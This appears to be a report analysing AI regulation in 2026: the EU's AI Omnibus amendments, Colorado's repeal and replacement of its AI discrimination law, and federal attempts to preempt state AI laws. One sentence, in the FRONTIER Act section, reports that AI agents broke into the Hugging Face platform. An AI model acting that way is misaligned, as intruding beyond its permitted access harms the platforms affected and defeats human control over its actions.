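| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | Ready by August 2026 | Ready by August 2027 | Date |
| AI in machinery | The Act's high-risk duties | Similar duties under machinery law, by 2 August 2028 | Scope |
| Meaning of "safety component" | A vaguer definition | Excludes AI used only for purposes such as convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety | Scope |
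| Sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 | Duty |
| Quality-management relief | Microenterprises only | All small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies | Duty |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level | Companies take measures to support it | Duty |
| Register entries for systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Longer | Shorter | Duty |
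| Notified bodies | Separate applications under different laws | One application where product law allows it | Feedback |
| AI Office | A supervisory role with unclear limits | Sole supervisor of certain systems, with detailed powers | Feedback |

The Omnibus also extends several concessions, including a simplified form for technical documentation, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized business.

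The AI Office is now the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and some systems from police forces and financial institutions. The Office also supervises AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to systems, make a company's promises binding and impose fines. Putting scarce specialists in one place could improve corrective capacity, but it also means that fewer regulators will be trying different approaches to the same systems.

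Other changes in the Omnibus affect the feedback by making the old template easier to use. Notified bodies that already test products may assess the AI inside them for a transitional period if they meet certain conditions, and must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission must also request joint standards, so that a manufacturer can satisfy the AI Act and a product law at the same time. This should save companies money, but it also ties the two sets of rules more closely together and makes either one harder to replace. In the urn model, these changes strengthen the pull of the common choice.

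The amendment removes machinery from the Act's main high-risk regime, but most of the Act's template will survive in machinery law. The Commission must add AI requirements to that law that reflect the Act's own, and manufacturers may use the Act's standards until machinery has its own. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where other product laws already protect people well enough for some of the Act's duties to be reduced. These powers could lead to real sectoral alternatives, but companies cannot use those alternatives until the Commission has written the rules.

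The amendment left much of the Act in place, including the four risk levels, the Annex III list of sensitive uses and the core requirements for high-risk systems. It also kept standards, conformity assessment and notified bodies, as well as the separate duties for general-purpose models.

Under a provision that predates the delay, high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A single unit sold before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same model. The delay therefore exempts more systems and gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

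### Simplification, delay or rollback?

The Omnibus passed Parliament by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), presents the Omnibus as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions and risk-based approach. There is a good case for this view, because applying the duties without standards or functioning authorities would have imposed costs at once and might have protected few people, while each country interpreted the general wording in its own way. Some of the relief is also conditional, since the Commission can relax a duty for a regulated product only where another law protects people at least as well. But this does little to help anyone whom a hiring or credit system treats unfairly during the extra sixteen months.

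In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the EU has postponed the problem without solving it. A company that could not comply because a standard was missing may still lack it when the new deadline arrives. The standards also have to work across healthcare, policing and education, and what suits one field may be nearly meaningless in another. Merging two assessments into one helps only if enough notified bodies are qualified to do both, and such bodies are scarce.

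Raposo similarly argues that companies have little reason to volunteer for sandboxes. Those that join and act in good faith are safe from fines but remain liable for any harm they cause. The new EU-wide sandbox, which the AI Office may set up with priority access for smaller firms, doesn't change these terms.

Events since then partly support this criticism. CEN and CENELEC's first harmonised AI standard, on quality management, came out 41 months after the Commission's request, and European Parliament Research reported in October 2026 that the rest were still in development. The Annex III duties were then less than fourteen months away. Raposo goes too far in calling the changes "more cosmetic than real", since a new supervisor and the removal of machinery are substantial. The Omnibus may also have added complexity. A commentary from Jean Monnet Saar, a European-law site, criticised the proposal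 as piecemeal technical changes that even specialists struggle to interpret.

Many businesses had hoped for more from the EU's simplification drive, which includes the AI amendment. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the whole drive. Firms called it too slow, too costly and too complicated. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules but poor at removing them.

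For AI, the best argument on this side is that investors can't tell from a later deadline whether a product has a future in Europe. Silicon Continent describes an American entrepreneur who was building software that adapts lessons to each pupil and refused to enter the European market. The Act treats such software as high-risk and forbids it to infer pupils' emotions. The Omnibus delays the high-risk duties but leaves both the classification and the emotion rule in place. This is one anecdote, however, and some firms, including banks, were pleased to have more time (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

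Digital-rights groups say the amendment weakens protection. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises a joint analysis with Amnesty International, Access Now and others. The groups argue that organisations already use AI in workplaces, public services and policing, so each month of delay leaves the people affected without safeguards that the EU had promised them. They object to the change for machinery because AI in a factory can set the pace of work or monitor workers, while machinery law mainly concerns physical safety. They also worry that shorter register entries will make it harder for outsiders to check a company that has decided its own system is not high-risk. Lawmakers rejected a Commission proposal to abolish those entries altogether, which the groups count as a success.

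Their argument about precedent is the most relevant to path dependence. If the EU will reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies can treat the implementation period as a second chance to weaken it. This could itself create a feedback loop, because companies that expect another delay will prepare less, and their lack of preparation will then be an argument for granting one. One postponement can't show that such a loop exists, but a second one before December 2027 would make it much more plausible.

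### The nudification ban as a test

During the negotiations, lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if it markets a system for that purpose, or if its system can readily produce such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or organisation using a system breaks the ban only by using it to produce such material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

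The ban became law just under two years after the Act entered into force. Legislators noticed a harm that the 2024 text had not specifically addressed and agreed on a remedy, so the Act as a whole is not locked in. Silicon Continent went too far in 2025 when it claimed that the EU's system had no mechanism to encourage self-correction. The article was more accurate in observing that omnibus bills extend deadlines and trim reporting duties without reopening the substance. The AI amendment did much the same for most of the high-risk regime.

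The ban is a weaker test of whether the product-safety template is locked in, because it doesn't use the template. It joins the Act's list of prohibited practices, which don't depend on harmonised standards or notified bodies. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms this is layering, since lawmakers added a rule beside the existing ones. The ban was probably also easier to pass, because few respectable companies would defend such apps in public. AlgorithmWatch complains that the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans, and that lawmakers still left emotion recognition aimed at migrants legal.

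Mazzini wants to close specific gaps, much as the ban does, and this might be one alternative to the high-risk regime. Raposo also praises the ban as a fix for a specific and demonstrable problem. But bans suit practices that society wants to stop altogether, and most people want medical AI or credit scoring to continue and to work properly. The duty to have reasonable safeguards may be easier to apply to such systems. Authorities judge those safeguards by the current state of the art and by whether they demonstrably reduce the prohibited output, so a provider needs no certificate in advance. Regulators could in principle judge hiring software similarly, by testing whether it discriminates, but the Omnibus does not let them do this instead of conformity assessment.

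It's also unclear how well the ban will work. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification sites were still online in the EU on the day the ban began, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had attracted over 38 million visits worldwide in October, more than six million of them from the EU. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools. Google and Meta have their European headquarters in Ireland, where the national AI office was only five months old. One day is far too short to judge enforcement, but so far the EU has shown only that it can notice a problem and decide on a remedy, two of the three parts of corrective capacity.

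The Omnibus has not yet restored choice for high-risk systems. As of December 2026, it has not given companies or national regulators a better alternative to the Act's high-risk regime that they can use. The sectoral rules that the Commission must write by 2027 and 2028 might provide one, but it will be hard to judge whether they are better because the original duties have never applied and nobody has been able to measure how well they protect people.

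## Colorado's AI law: enacted, delayed, repealed and replaced

Colorado went further than the EU, which postponed its high-risk rules but kept them. In May 2024, Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. Two years later, before any company had to comply, its legislature repealed the law and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

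Both laws cover AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit. They place duties on the developer, which makes the system, and on the deployer, which uses it. The 2024 law was meant to stop these systems from discriminating. The 2026 law mainly gives people information about a decision and some ways to contest it.

### Two years of revision

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) on 17 May 2024, with its duties set to take effect on 1 February 2026. Polis had doubts from the outset and, according to National Law Review, wrote to legislators urging them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect. In 2025 legislators delayed the start to 30 June 2026. *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, a page from the AI auditing firm BABL AI, notes that the delay preserved the law's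 structure. The governor's AI policy working group also drafted a replacement. Boudjalis's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a shift from prescriptive governance requirements to disclosure.

On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. Its grounds included free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection (National Law Review, 2026). xAI argued that the law would force developers to re-engineer their models' outputs to suit the state's views. Two weeks later the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, in the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law. The department's complaint alleged that the law both compelled and authorised discrimination based on race, sex and religion (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic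 Discrimination Law*, 2026). "Authorised" probably refers to an exemption in the 2024 text for systems used only to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

The court has never ruled on these arguments. Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked it to suspend the deadlines in the case because legislators might soon replace or amend the law. A magistrate judge granted the request on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the order shields companies from investigation and penalties for any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction.

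Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it less than two weeks later, on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that the bill had broad bipartisan support.

### The duties compared

The table sets the 2024 law beside the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

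| Subject | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by the system | No such duty, though other anti-discrimination laws still apply |
| Impact assessments | Deployers assess each system every year and within 90 days of a substantial change | None |
| Notice that AI is in use | Directly to each person where possible, with a description of the system | A prominent public notice is enough |
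| Explanation of an adverse decision | The principal reasons, how the AI contributed, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a plain description of the decision and the AI's role; details of the system and data on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable", by a trained person who can overrule the decision |
| Correcting data | A chance to correct any wrong personal data that the system processed | Instructions for correcting factually wrong or materially inaccurate data, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
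| Liability between developer and deployer | Separate duties for each, with no rule for dividing fault | In discrimination cases, each answers for its share of the fault |
| Time to cure a violation | No set period, but a defence for companies that find and fix their own violations and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a notice, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; this provision expires in 2030 |
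| Who may sue under the law | Only the attorney general | Only the attorney general |

The 2026 law also drops the duties to run a risk-management programme and to tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system has discriminated. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were already exempt from the programme and the impact assessments under certain conditions.

Neither law lets people sue for a violation of its own provisions. Someone who believes that a hiring system discriminated can still bring a claim under Colorado's older anti-discrimination law, and the new liability rules apply to such claims. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. The new law also voids contract clauses that would make one company pay for the other's discrimination. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises clients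 to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. In Burnat and Davidson's model, customers monitor a system more closely when they can credibly demand compensation from its vendor, so this provision could partly substitute for the duties that legislators removed.

The threshold for coverage changed too. The 2024 law covered an AI output if it assisted a decision and could alter the outcome, while the 2026 law requires the output to be more than a trivial factor and to affect the outcome. Suppose a bank employee looks at an AI credit score, reads the whole file and refuses the loan. The 2024 law would have applied because the score could have altered the outcome. For the 2026 law to apply, somebody has to establish that the score affected the outcome, and the bank holds most of the evidence.

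The 2026 law also has a broader exemption for health care than the 2024 law. It excuses most hospitals, doctors and health insurers from its main duties, except when they make employment decisions. The new law reaches further in other respects, because it has no exemption for small companies and it protects people from outside Colorado who apply for opportunities there.

### Improvement or retreat?

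PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as shifting the focus from the technology to the real-world outcomes of AI systems. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* instead describes it as replacing a broader anti-discrimination framework with narrower transparency requirements.

MultiState's description fits the text better, because the legislature removed the duties that dealt most directly with outcomes. Suppose a hiring system rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men. Each rejected woman might receive an accurate description of the decision, find no mistake in her data and have a trained reviewer reconsider her application. Nobody would have to compare the rejection rates, so the pattern could go unnoticed. The 2024 law would have required a large employer to check every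 year that its system was not discriminating.

But the old duties might not have worked. Completing the required documents would have given a company a legal presumption that it had taken reasonable care, which could have encouraged the proxy compliance that Burnat and Davidson describe. The attorney general could have demanded the impact assessments, but the public could not have obtained them through open-records requests. A company might have produced a weak assessment every year without anyone outside it noticing.

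Some evidence suggests that legislators improved the law. The 2024 text required human review without specifying what it involved, so a reviewer could have approved whatever the system recommended. The 2026 text requires the reviewer to consider the primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. It also sets a deadline for explanations and requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the old law only permitted. Robert Rodriguez, the lead Senate sponsor in 2024, also sponsored the replacement, and the original's two lead House sponsors signed on to it. They may have thought the new version was better, or that it was the best they could still get.

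The legislators never saw the law in operation. They had two years of objections, legal advice and drafting, from which they could learn that a definition was vague or a duty expensive, but not how much discrimination an annual assessment would have found.

Organised opposition better explains the deletions. Business groups had particularly criticised the risk-management and impact-assessment duties, as Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) reports, and the legislature removed both. It also removed the duty of care, the main target of xAI's suit. The suit probably wasn't decisive, because the governor had wanted changes since 2024 and the parties were already telling the court about a possible replacement two weeks after xAI filed. Pressure from Washington continued after the repeal, with a federal proposal still targeting the 2024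 law that July (Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Path dependence did not produce this opposition. The companies that objected were powerful before Colorado had an AI law, and they gained nothing from the rule they wanted to remove. Their ordinary influence and a governor who shared some of their concerns are enough to explain the result.

### Repeal before feedback

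Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the 2024 law "never implemented", so it had little chance to create the feedback that entrenches a rule. Inspectors had not learned to read its impact assessments, nor had employers used them to defend themselves. In the urn model, this corresponds to changing course while the urn holds few balls.

Companies that prepared early could have generated some feedback. The 2024 law gave a legal advantage to companies that used either of two recognised AI risk management frameworks, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization. A company that had already adopted one would have had a reason to defend the law, because its rivals would have had to catch up. Adaptive expectations work in this way, but the law's prospects kept changing, which gave companies good reason to wait. The 2026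 law offers no similar legal advantage for using these frameworks.

The case is therefore only weak evidence that timing matters, since nobody can observe what would have happened if the same law had been in force for five years. The EU's high-risk duties had not started either when legislators amended them, yet they survived. One possible reason is that Colorado needed only a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, while the EU needed agreement between Parliament and 27 governments. If so, the EU's duties were harder to remove because of its legislative procedure, not because of feedback from rules already in force.

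Colorado also fails the test of restored choice because it had not lost the choice. Legislators could have passed a disclosure law in 2024. The new law may prove better than the old one, but the state gave up the chance to find out when it repealed the old one without trying it. This is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma, and it leaves other legislatures considering a duty of care with no results from Colorado to consult.

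Some variety remains among the states. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but differ from it substantially, as Zweifel-Keegan's comparison shows. California regulates a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, while Colorado also covers systems that merely guide or assist. California generally requires companies to let people opt out of automated decisions or appeal to a human who can overturn them. Over the next few years, researchers could study which approach uncovers more wrong decisions.

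### Draft rules and another request for time

The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* gives the timetable for writing detailed rules under the 2026 law. Weiser's office published a draft on 11 August and planned to release a revised version by 23 September, but that version is dated 6 October. A public hearing followed on 26 October. The rules will also implement a separate Colorado law on chatbot safety.

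The August draft contained standards for human review and for the explanations that companies must give after an adverse decision (Byte Back (2026)). According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), these standards went well beyond the statute, and regulators asked the public to choose between two tests for when an AI tool affects a decision.

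The October draft deals with the problem of the bank employee and the credit score. It presumes that the AI influenced a decision if the AI's output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company can rebut this presumption, for instance by showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some force, because a good reviewer and a good system will often agree. But companies know how their staff reached a decision and applicants do not, which is a reason to make companies produce the evidence.

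Crenshaw also says the Chamber wants the duties under the rules to start at least twelve months after the final rules appear. Otherwise it wants a grace period or staged dates, with the most burdensome duties first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that other business groups, including some from technology and banking, complained at the hearing about the short time for implementation. EPIC, a privacy organisation, joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

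The complaint about time is reasonable, because the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt rules and the duties start the same day. A company could get the final text only a few weeks before it has to comply. European companies made a similar argument about missing standards. If final rules came out in December 2026, a twelve-month extension would move Colorado's duties to December 2027, 22 months after the original start date.

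The October draft still keeps the January date. Weiser's office offered leniency instead, promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw replies that this promise does not bind the office later and asks the office to write it into the rules. The Chamber also recognises that the office may lack the power to postpone the duties. That seems likely, because the statute applies to decisions made from 1 January. If so, only the legislature could grant a real extension.

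People are therefore calling for a delay again, but Colorado had not granted one by 20 November, when Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January as the compliance deadline. The law already allows a milder kind of delay, since a company that receives a notice of violation will usually have 60 days to correct the problem. The attorney general need not offer this period for knowing or repeated violations. From January 2028 the attorney general's office must also report each year how many cases it has brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. But this duty and the 60-day period both expire on 1 January 2030, so the legislature is guaranteed only two reports.

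Enforcement may be light simply because there is little money for it. The Colorado General Assembly gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the year to June 2027, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. The law will be in force for only half of that year, and the 2024 law provided no money, but $46,190 is still very little for supervising automated decisions across a whole state.

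Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended. It is unclear whether the judge's April order, which concerned the 2024 law, would prevent the attorney general from enforcing the replacement. xAI would probably need new arguments to challenge the 2026 law, because most of its case concerned a duty to prevent discrimination, which Colorado has now repealed.

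## Attempts to override state AI laws from Washington

Colorado's legislature could repeal only its own law, but Congress could override such laws in every state at once, which is called preemption. Since May 2025, Republican leaders in Washington have tried to preempt state AI laws through a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a series of drafts, the latest with Democratic partners. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted a preemption statute. These efforts matter for the diversity of policy options because most of the variety in American AI regulation comes from the states.

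### What the states have tried

When one state adopts a rule, others can see how it works and then copy, improve or avoid it. Laws on companion chatbots, which maintain an ongoing relationship with a user, are a recent example. In 2025 California and New York required operators to warn people that these chatbots are not human and to address risks such as self-harm. Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states enacted 14 more chatbot laws in the first half of 2026, most of them building on those two. The newer laws differ on age checks and parental supervision, so researchers may eventually be able to compare them.

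| Type of state law | Enacted in 2025 | Enacted by 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws of all types | 159 (121 by 1 July) | 109 |
| Companion chatbots | 2 | 14 |
| Safety of the most advanced ("frontier") models | 2 | None, though Illinois had passed a bill |
| Data centres, counted separately | 37 (27 by 1 July) | 28 |

Brennen also counted at least six new laws in 2026 restricting how health insurers use AI. Other trackers report different totals, probably because they define an AI law differently or stop counting on different dates. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* uses a count in which states enacted 136 of 1,136 AI bills in 2025. Only 26 of those laws directly regulated AI companies. Many of the other bills concerned government itself. The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* found that the most common theme was how the public sector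 governs AI, with 223 bills.

Pressure from Washington may already have discouraged some states. By July 2026, 29 states had enacted an AI law that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But the legislative calendar could account for up to four states of the difference, because Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*.

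The states that did not legislate also had more federal broadband money at stake, an average of $921 million against $742 million for those that did. This is weak evidence that fear of losing the money deterred them, because the difference depends on California, which Brennen expected to legislate later in the year. Counting California among the states that legislated reverses the comparison.

### A moratorium, a defence bill and an executive order

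The first and broadest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing AI regulations, part of a budget bill that the House of Representatives passed by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May 2025. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that late changes exempted state laws with criminal penalties, and that senators of both parties were already objecting. In July the Senate struck the moratorium from the bill by 99 votes to 1.

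Technology companies and the White House's AI chief then tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. On 2 December, House majority leader Steve Scalise said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reports. He added that Republicans were looking for other places.

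President Trump acted alone nine days later. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he ordered the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme. He also told other agencies to consider giving grants only to states that agreed not to enforce such laws. Trump asked advisers to draft legislation, but told them not to override state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. States have since been especially active on child safety and data centres, though legislators would probably have taken up both subjects anyway.

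A president can direct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law, so the order depended on courts, grants and agency rules. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that the Justice Department created its task force on 9 January but the other agencies missed their March deadlines. The Commerce Department still had not published its list in late June. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal consumer law overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's, which had already been repealed. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

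The task force's best-known action was to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Jung counts this as a victory because enforcement stopped, but the court never ruled on the law. In June, the Associated Press's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) reported no sign that the White House had gone to court against a state's AI law. The two accounts are compatible if one counts only suits the government starts itself. As Jung points out, lawsuits can challenge only one law at a time, and the government has a harder task when no company has sued first.

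The administration returned to Congress on 20 March 2026 with a four-page legislative framework. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and set a single national standard instead, according to eWeek's *Trump Releases Federal AI Blueprint to Shape US Tech Policy*. The plan would also have shielded developers from some lawsuits and avoided creating a new rulemaking agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) warned that it could fail for lack of consensus, and Congress has not enacted it.

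### Bargaining over a federal law

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June. It would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, it offered states' defenders federal requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers would have had to publish plans for preventing catastrophes and would have faced fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

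*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the draft as "federalizing" the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois, so that similar duties would apply nationally and state attorneys general could help enforce them. It also lists a California law on disclosing training data among those the draft would simply override. Roll Call notes that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

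The draft's reach was also uncertain. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to look at what a state law does, regardless of its wording. The Supreme Court took that approach when California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the justices held that the sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. A state might order chatbot operators to protect children, but if companies could comply only by retraining the model, a court might treat the order as a rule about development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly have overridden Colorado's replacement law too.

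Members of both parties objected to the draft, and a group of House Democrats working on AI said it was unfit even as a basis for discussion. In late July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed parts of the bill but still opposed its preemption language. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August Suhas Subramanyam, who supports the bill, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before.

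On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a plan for "floor preemption". It would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal bill does, but would override weaker ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes this plan and the bill's earlier wording.

| Proposal | State laws it would block | State laws it would leave | What it offered in return |
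|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, May 2025 | Those regulating AI systems, for ten years | General laws and those with criminal penalties | Almost nothing |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Those "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | General laws and those on the use or deployment of AI | Federal safety plans, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | General laws and those on users, deployers, children and state purchasing | Federal rules on the same three subjects |
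| Trahan's plan, November 2026 | Those weaker than the federal law | Those that protect people more | A national minimum |

The elections make the last row more likely than the first. Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differences between states to continue but sees a better chance of a federal standard. But Trump can still veto a bill, and his stated aim is a "minimally burdensome" standard. A national minimum would not achieve that if California could add any rules it wanted.

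### Is the patchwork itself a form of lock-in?

Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules favour companies that are already large. Suppose a ten-person firm sells hiring software nationwide. It needs legal advice on what each state means by an automated decision, and pays about as much for it as a rival with a thousand times the revenue. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) makes the technology industry's general case, citing definitions, duties and enforcement standards that differ between states. If these costs keep new firms out, established firms face less competition and can more easily afford to comply with the next set of rules.

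States may also experiment less than their number suggests. OpenAI supported the Illinois frontier-model bill, calling it "reverse federalism" because the rules of a few big states can become the norm for companies everywhere. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, written for start-ups, reports this as a sign of how widely the state laws are felt. Once a company has built its products to satisfy California, it gains little by offering a different version in Idaho. This coordination effect could leave the country with one rule that most Americans had no vote on, whereas Congress at least represents every state.

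Bullock opposes the June draft as written, but argues that regulating frontier AI may become a matter of national security, and that only the federal government has the staff and legal powers to do that well. The Illinois law requires audits but lets companies choose and pay their auditors, who would then compete for business by being lenient. The June draft would have let a federal agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, license auditors and withdraw their licences. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the agency, which has been running on $15 million.

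The argument about competence is the most persuasive of these, since no state could easily build such an agency. The claim about small firms is harder to judge. In his order, Trump asserts that start-ups suffer most but gives no estimate of the cost. Twenty-six laws directly regulated AI companies in 2025, far fewer than the thousand or more bills that supporters of preemption tend to cite. The frontier-model laws mainly target the largest developers, but some state laws also apply to small ones, including California's rule on training data, which has no size threshold.

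### What a federal ceiling would cost

Roll Call quotes Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the June draft would turn today's floor for state AI laws "into a federal ceiling". The draft's history supports this worry, because its sponsors took some of its transparency rules almost word for word from California's law, and Illinois had already passed a requirement for outside audits. If the 2025 moratorium had passed, those states could not have enforced the rules that Congress later wanted to copy.

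Bullock is more concerned about the laws that states have not written yet. A three-year freeze would cover 2027, 2028 and 2029, when legislators will probably see harms from more capable AI systems that few people took seriously in 2026. Federal laws have also proved far harder to pass than state ones, so Congress might leave a 2026 framework in place long after it stopped being adequate. In terms of Collingridge's dilemma, states would lose control over AI development at about the time they learned how to use that control.

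Preemption might therefore improve one part of corrective capacity and damage another. A well-funded federal agency could notice failures that a state attorney general would miss, but if the agency or Congress did nothing, fewer governments could act instead.

The case for state experiments still depends on states running them and someone measuring the results. Colorado repealed its duty to prevent discrimination before anyone had to comply, and Brennen describes a near-total collapse of such broad laws in 2026. States abandoned this option without a federal statute forcing them to. If companies apply California's rules nationwide, researchers will also struggle to find an unaffected state for comparison.

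### Would a three-year freeze end after three years?

Trahan's office presents the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to stay engaged. Congress took a similar approach in October 1998, when it passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act. For three years, the Act barred states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access or discriminating against online commerce in their taxes. It also created a commission to work out a longer-term policy during the pause. The commission reported in 2000 but did not reach the two-thirds majority it needed to make formal recommendations on the main issues.

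Congress extended the moratorium in 2001, let it lapse in November 2003, and restored it retroactively a year later. It extended the moratorium again in 2007, passed several short extensions after 2014, and made it permanent in February 2016. States that had taxed internet access before the 1998 Act were allowed to continue until 2020.

Feedback may have helped the ban last, because once households were used to untaxed access, letting it expire would have looked like a tax increase, and most states had no revenue from such a tax to defend. But Congress may have kept renewing the ban simply because voters liked it, which would not require lock-in. Voters would probably have disliked a tax on internet access in 1998 as well.

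An AI freeze would start with much weaker support, judging by the 99–1 vote. Its expiry date would also help opponents, because if Congress deadlocked, the freeze would lapse and the states would automatically regain their powers. But while a state can restart a tax fairly quickly, supervising AI developers takes specialists, who may have left after three years without work. Companies would by then have arranged their audits and paperwork around the federal rules, and could reasonably argue that fifty new regimes would be more disruptive than in 2026. The 1998 precedent shows that an expiry date alone offers little protection once extending a freeze is easier than ending it, though it doesn't show that temporary freezes always become permanent.

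Retroactive renewal might also discourage state legislators from passing AI laws during a lapse, since Congress could cancel those laws a few months later.

### Campaign money

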